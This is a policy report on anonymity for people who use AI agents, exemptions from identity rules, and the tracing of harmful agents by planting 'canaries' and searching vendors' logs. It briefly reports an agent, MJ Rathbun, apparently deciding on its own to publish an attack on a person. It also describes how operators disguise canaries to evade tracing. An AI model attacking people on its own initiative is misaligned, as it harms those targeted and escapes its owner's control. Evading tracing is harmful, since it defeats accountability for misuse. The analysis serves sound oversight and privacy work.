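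*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) concerned Margaret McIntyre, who handed out leaflets against a school tax and signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because state law required a name and address on election leaflets. Ohio argued that names prevent fraud. The court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It replied that Ohio already had laws against false election statements, while this one also punished anonymous leaflets that were entirely true.

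Two later cases involved rules more like a registry. In *Watchtower Bible v. Stratton* (2002), the court struck down a village's requirement that people get a permit before going door to door for a cause, partly because it deprived them of anonymity. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it rejected California's routine collection of the names of charities' major donors. California was supposed to keep the names confidential, so a register may be unconstitutional even if the government promises that only officials will see it.

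Courts allow some identity checks that affect speech. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020) that Germany could require buyers of prepaid SIM cards to identify themselves, mainly because the carriers stored only basic details and the law limited who could see them. A European government could therefore probably defend a narrow register of agents that an American court would reject.

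All of these cases concern people who spoke or acted for themselves. How far they protect someone who uses an agent depends on what the agent does. Suppose the woman who wants to start a union branch writes a leaflet and her agent posts it on a local forum. She chose the words, and the agent does the work of a printer. It would be odd if she lost McIntyre's protection because software posted the leaflet. McIntyre probably also protects her if she tells the agent what to argue and it writes the leaflet, since people have always been able to hire someone to write for them.

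The claim to anonymity is weaker when the agent decides for itself what to publish, as MJ Rathbun apparently did when it attacked Scott Shambaugh. It is hard to call that post the owner's speech if no person chose its message. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Readers may have a right to receive the post, but that doesn't obviously give the agent's owner a right to stay anonymous.

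Most errands aren't speech, and a government can require a name for a hotel booking or a bank loan, whether a person or an agent makes the request. *NAACP v. Alabama* could still limit how the government uses those records. A register that links agents to people, combined with a union's website logs, would reveal who was interested in joining, even if they had published nothing.

The First Amendment also binds only the government. If Amazon or a forum chooses to refuse anonymous agents, the woman can't rely on *McIntyre*. A law can weaken anonymity a good deal by encouraging companies to demand names, and this is harder to challenge in court than an order.

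### Which people need an exemption

Compulsory identifiers would put different people at risk from different parties, so one exemption won't suit them all.

| Who | Who must not find out | What the rule has to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | The employer, sometimes the state | Sending or publishing a document without a traceable label |
| Journalist | The subject of the investigation, and anyone looking for the source | Reading public pages and contacting people without naming the newsroom |
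| Abuse survivor | The abuser, who may know her documents and passwords | Finding shelter, transport and legal help without a home address or an old account |
| Researcher | The company under study | Testing a service without being recognised |

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether hotels quote higher prices to agents acting for foreign customers. If the researcher's agents have to name the university, a hotel can give them its best prices and still overcharge other foreign customers.

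If whistleblowers, survivors and investigative journalists could apply for exemptions, the office that grants the exemptions would hold a short, valuable list of them. Applying would also create the kind of record that UCC Media Justice (2026), NNEDV, the ACLU and other groups object to in a joint letter, which says a survivor shouldn't have to create "a record that leads back to their door" to get a phone.

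Applicants also need proof, and getting it can be dangerous. When the FCC was designing a subsidised phone service for abuse survivors, a Colorado emergency-call authority warned that fetching financial documents from an abuser's home could put the applicant "in peril" (Communications Daily, 2023). EPIC and other groups asked the FCC to accept survivors' word without requiring a third party to vouch for them. They also asked it to collect as little data as possible, because some abusers have friends in the police or are officers themselves.

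Whistleblowers have a different difficulty because they would have to apply before leaking anything, and few people would tell a government office that they may soon need to expose one. Journalists could apply through their employers, but the state would then decide who counts as a journalist, and freelancers would do worst.

The exemption can help identify the person who uses it. Suppose two million people in a country use agents and 400 of them hold an exemption. If an exempt agent publishes a ministry's secret memo, investigators have 400 suspects instead of two million, and perhaps only three of those work at the ministry. An anonymous credential could prevent the website from learning which of the 400 was responsible, but it couldn't make the group larger.

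For whistleblowers and survivors, then, having to apply for an exemption mostly defeats its purpose. The requirement suits researchers better, because a university can apply months in advance, its staff aren't usually in danger, and the regulator can keep the approval secret from the company under study. An ethics committee could check the plan, as it does for other research involving deception.

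If people could declare themselves exempt without proof, they would avoid the dangerous paperwork, but fraudsters would make the same declaration. Claiming the exemption would also mark people as members of a small group if honest people who don't need it never claim it.

A better solution is to exempt activities, so that nobody has to apply for an exemption. The National Consumer Law Center does this for phones by distinguishing the purchase of one SIM card in a shop from a bulk order. A rule for agents could require an identifier that leads to a person for large payments or bulk messages, but not for reading, searching, posting or small purchases. A survivor looking for a shelter would then look like anyone else reading a web page, and a whistleblower would be one of two million people who may post without a label.

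Fraudsters would try to stay below the limits by splitting one large operation into many small ones. According to TransNexus, the American Bankers Association and its allies oppose lighter checks on low-volume business callers for this reason. The limits therefore have to make splitting difficult. For phones, the National Consumer Law Center suggests watching for prepaid accounts that make far more calls than a person or family would. Websites could do the same with agents by using rate-limited anonymous credentials.

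## Tracing one harmful agent without labelling all of them

If a rule exempts reading, posting and small purchases, some harmful agents will carry no label. Investigators may still trace them, because many agents send what they read to a model vendor, which logs it under an account. Chocron and colleagues propose using those logs to find a particular agent after it has caused trouble, without requiring other agents to identify themselves.

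### How the search works

Suppose an unlabelled agent returns to the Lisbon hotel's website every hour to reserve rooms and cancel them. The hotel complains to an authority, which could be the police, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation. The trace then takes four steps:

1. The authority arranges for the website to show the agent a canary, which is a recognisable signal such as the invented reference code QK48-R7ZD. The agent reads the page at 14:03 and passes the text to its model.
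2. The authority doesn't know which vendor the agent uses, so it sends the code to every participating vendor with a narrow time window, such as 14:02 to 14:04.
3. Each vendor's software searches the text that customers' agents sent to its models in those two minutes.
4. One vendor finds the code and looks up the account behind the session. It can warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend the account. It can also give the result to the authority for an investigation.

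| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Whether the agent stops | The vendor or the account |
| Authority | Which vendor found a match, and the account if the vendor discloses it | What other customers' sessions contain |
| Vendor | Which account's agent read the code | What the agent did at the hotel, unless the authority explains |
| Operator | Nothing until the vendor acts | That a search took place |

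### Exact codes and canaries carried by meaning

A random code works well for tracing the agents of careless operators, because it should appear in only one session and these agents won't try to remove it. The code can still get lost in ordinary processing, for example if a voice agent mishears it or a browsing agent summarises the page before passing it to its model. Codes are more likely to survive in visible text or file names than in hidden parts of a page.

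An operator who wants to hide can remove an exact code without harming the agent, so in these cases Chocron and colleagues use canaries carried by meaning, which are combinations of ordinary features. These might be the caller's mood, the topic and a habit of speech in a phone call, or the purpose and layout of a web page. The authority lists possible features, secretly picks several, and works them into what the agent will read. The vendor's software scores each session for the chosen features and reports those that contain enough of them.

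Removing these features deprives the agent of information it needs. A scam agent has to detect that its victim is frightened, and about what, to choose its next line. The operator also doesn't know which features the authority picked, so to hide them reliably, the operator would have to remove much of what the agent reads.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings, none of which used a real vendor's logs:

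- For conversations, a language model wrote 200,000 synthetic exchanges of twelve turns each. The researchers planted features by rewriting some of the user's turns, and used about 180,000 unmarked conversations to measure false matches.
- For web browsing, they marked 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages.
- For hacking, they built an agent that attempted fifteen security challenges on purpose-built websites. They measured false matches on 150 unmarked attempts.

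The software recovered every exact code that reached the model in the conversations and the security challenges. Canaries carried by meaning were less reliable.

| Setting | Features planted | Matches required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
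| Web pages | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Security challenges | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Security challenges | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

The detection rates for web pages and security challenges may be too high because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the software more material to analyze. The false-match rates for the security challenges are also imprecise because they come from so few attempts.

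The researchers then tested an operator who knew the full list of possible features and tried to disguise them. With five features planted, detection fell to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for security challenges and 19.2% for conversations. The method is therefore weakest in conversations, where scams happen. Planting nine features helped, but the vendor still found only 47% of the disguised conversations when it required four matches. Requiring two matches raised this to 92%, but would also produce more false matches.

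Disguising the features damaged the agents' work. It removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the nine-feature conversations. In the security challenges, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another. A scammer who sends thousands of messages might accept losses like these to avoid being caught.

### How many innocent sessions match

Suppose the authority plants nine features, each of which appears by chance in 10% of ordinary sessions, and the vendor reports any session with at least seven. If the features occur independently, the chance that an ordinary session has exactly seven is

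36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² ≈ 2.9 in a million

where 36 is the number of ways to choose seven features out of nine. Sessions with eight or nine bring the total to about 3 in a million. A search of 100,000 sessions would then produce 0.3 false matches on average.

Real features tend to occur together. An angry caller is more likely than a calm one to mention a refund, interrupt and repeat a question. Suppose 1% of sessions are angry complaints, and each feature has a 70% chance of appearing in them. Suppose also that each feature appears in slightly under 10% of other sessions, which keeps its overall rate at 10%. About 46% of the complaints would match, and the same search would produce roughly 460 false matches instead of 0.3.

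Chocron and colleagues do not assume that the features occur independently, and their results show that this assumption would have been wrong. In the security challenges, the software detected an average of 6.3 of the 28 possible features, or 22.5%, in an unmarked session. If the features were independent, all seven chosen ones would appear by chance in about 3 sessions per 100,000. The measured rate was 1,800 per 100,000, or 1.8%. Some of that gap probably arises because every session was an attempt at one of the same fifteen challenges.

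Even at the strictest setting shown for conversations, a search of 100,000 sessions would flag about 200 innocent ones and have a 79% chance of flagging the right one. A match is therefore a lead, and no vendor should suspend an account on a match alone. The authority could plant new features at the next encounter and ask which accounts matched both times. That would clear most innocent accounts, but a company whose agents handle thousands of complaints might match every time.

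### Agents that the search would miss

The method misses agents that run on downloaded models, and it works only if the authority can put a canary where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise the authority has to guess where the agent will go next, which is easy if it checks the same page every hour but much harder if it picks a new victim each time. An agent that books forty rooms once and never returns will not see a canary planted afterwards.

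There may be a way around this for careless operators. Under Chocron and colleagues' definition, an exact canary can be any text the agent read that is long enough to be unique in the search window. The hotel's website probably gave the agent forty booking references, and a vendor could search for those the next day. But if every website put a fresh code on every page, the codes would be close to a universal identifier, because anyone with the power to order a search could identify any visitor whose agent used a hosted model.

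### Whether vendors will have the logs

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of what customers send through its programming interface for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for deletion, with some exceptions. A hotel that discovers in March that a December booking was fake would usually be too late to trace the agent through these logs.

Some vendors agree to keep none of a business customer's text. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company expected the change to be unpopular, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

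Both companies have since moved towards leaving the logs with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that runs automated checks on text the customer stores and shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of an alert. Anthropic announced a similar system in September and is letting eligible customers go without data retention in the meantime.

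These systems protect customers' privacy, but they make a canary search harder. The automated checks could perhaps also look for a canary, though neither announcement mentions this. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic's alerts go straight to the customer. In a canary search, that customer would be the operator under investigation. This would be fine for a bank with a runaway agent, and large regulated companies are unlikely to run scams. But Anthropic has also seen misuse through credentials stolen from such companies, and a thief who controls the account might see the alert first.

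### Searching everyone's sessions to find one

Police have already used a vendor's logs to find an unknown person. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal warrant of this kind. The administrator of several child-abuse websites told an undercover agent what he had typed into ChatGPT and what it had answered. The government then obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account. The government also sought the person's other conversations and payment data, which is much more than a trace requires.

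This was a reverse search, which starts with a clue and searches many people's records for a suspect. Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited because the prompt and the long responses were so specific that a false match was very unlikely. A warrant for everyone who searched for a street address could identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. Searching for an exact canary is like the ChatGPT warrant because a false match is very unlikely. Searching for a canary carried by meaning is closer to the address search, because innocent people's sessions contain the same features.

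In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled on a warrant that made Google identify phones near a robbed bank. It held that obtaining a person's location records this way is a search under the Constitution, but left open whether such warrants are valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests the decision may affect warrants for everyone who typed a particular search term. It could affect canary searches for the same reason.

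In a canary search, the vendor's software examines every session in the window, but the authority sees none of the unrelated ones. The greater danger is that the authority could put a canary where innocent people's agents will find it. For example, police could place one on the union's guide to starting a branch, then ask vendors whose agents had read it. The matches would be correct but would identify people who had done nothing wrong. A rule should therefore require the authority to show each canary only to the agent under investigation, and forbid it to place one on a public page.

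Government demand for these logs is growing quickly. Pfefferkorn reports that OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024. OpenAI counted 309 in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026.

### Who may ask for a search

Chocron and colleagues would let police, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and other accountable organisations request searches. The vendor would record each request and limit the number. The list of eligible organisations is broad enough to include Amazon, which has an abuse team but also a commercial interest in finding out who runs rival shopping agents.

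Vendors' current policies don't fit canary searches well. OpenAI (2025) requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A canary search can't do this at the start, although the company did comply with the ChatGPT warrant. Private litigants can also seek user data through OpenAI's separate process for civil subpoenas (OpenAI, 2026).

A rule could treat stopping an agent and naming its owner as separate requests. An abuse team could ask a vendor to find the session and warn the customer, without learning whose account it was. Getting the name would require a court order and the other safeguards for unmasking. This would give the hotel most of what it needs against a careless operator, and give Amazon little reason to misuse the process.

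### Comparing a search with universal labels

In an invented example, a million people use agents that each visit 20 websites a day, and 500 incidents a year need tracing. All the agents use one vendor, and each search covers 100,000 sessions. The false-match rate for canaries carried by meaning is 0.2%, as in the stricter conversation test.

| | Universal labels | Exact-code search | Search by meaning |
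|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions examined for one incident | 1 | 100,000, by software | 100,000, by software |
| Innocent sessions flagged for one incident | 0, if the label is genuine | Almost none | 200 |
| Labelled visits that websites can store in a year | 7.3 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent sessions flagged in a year | 0, if the labels are genuine | Almost none | 100,000 |

For a single incident, a genuine label intrudes on fewer people than a search does, because the investigator looks up only one record. But over a year, labels create billions of records about harmless visits, while exact-code searches create almost none. Searching by meaning would flag one innocent session a year for every ten users, so it should be reserved for serious cases.

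The comparison also depends on how each system treats its records. If the labels are pairwise pseudonyms, websites can't easily join the 7.3 billion visits into profiles. A vendor's log contains the full text of what people asked their agents to do, so a leak would expose far more than a list of labels. Vendors already keep many of these logs for their own safety checks, so searching them adds little to that risk. But a law that banned zero retention, or forced vendors to keep everyone's text for longer, would increase the risk greatly. Lawmakers who want canary searches should therefore accept that some will fail because the logs are gone.

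Unlike a search, a label can let a hotel contact an agent's operator within minutes, even if the agent runs on a downloaded model. A delegation token also lets the hotel refuse a bad booking before accepting it.
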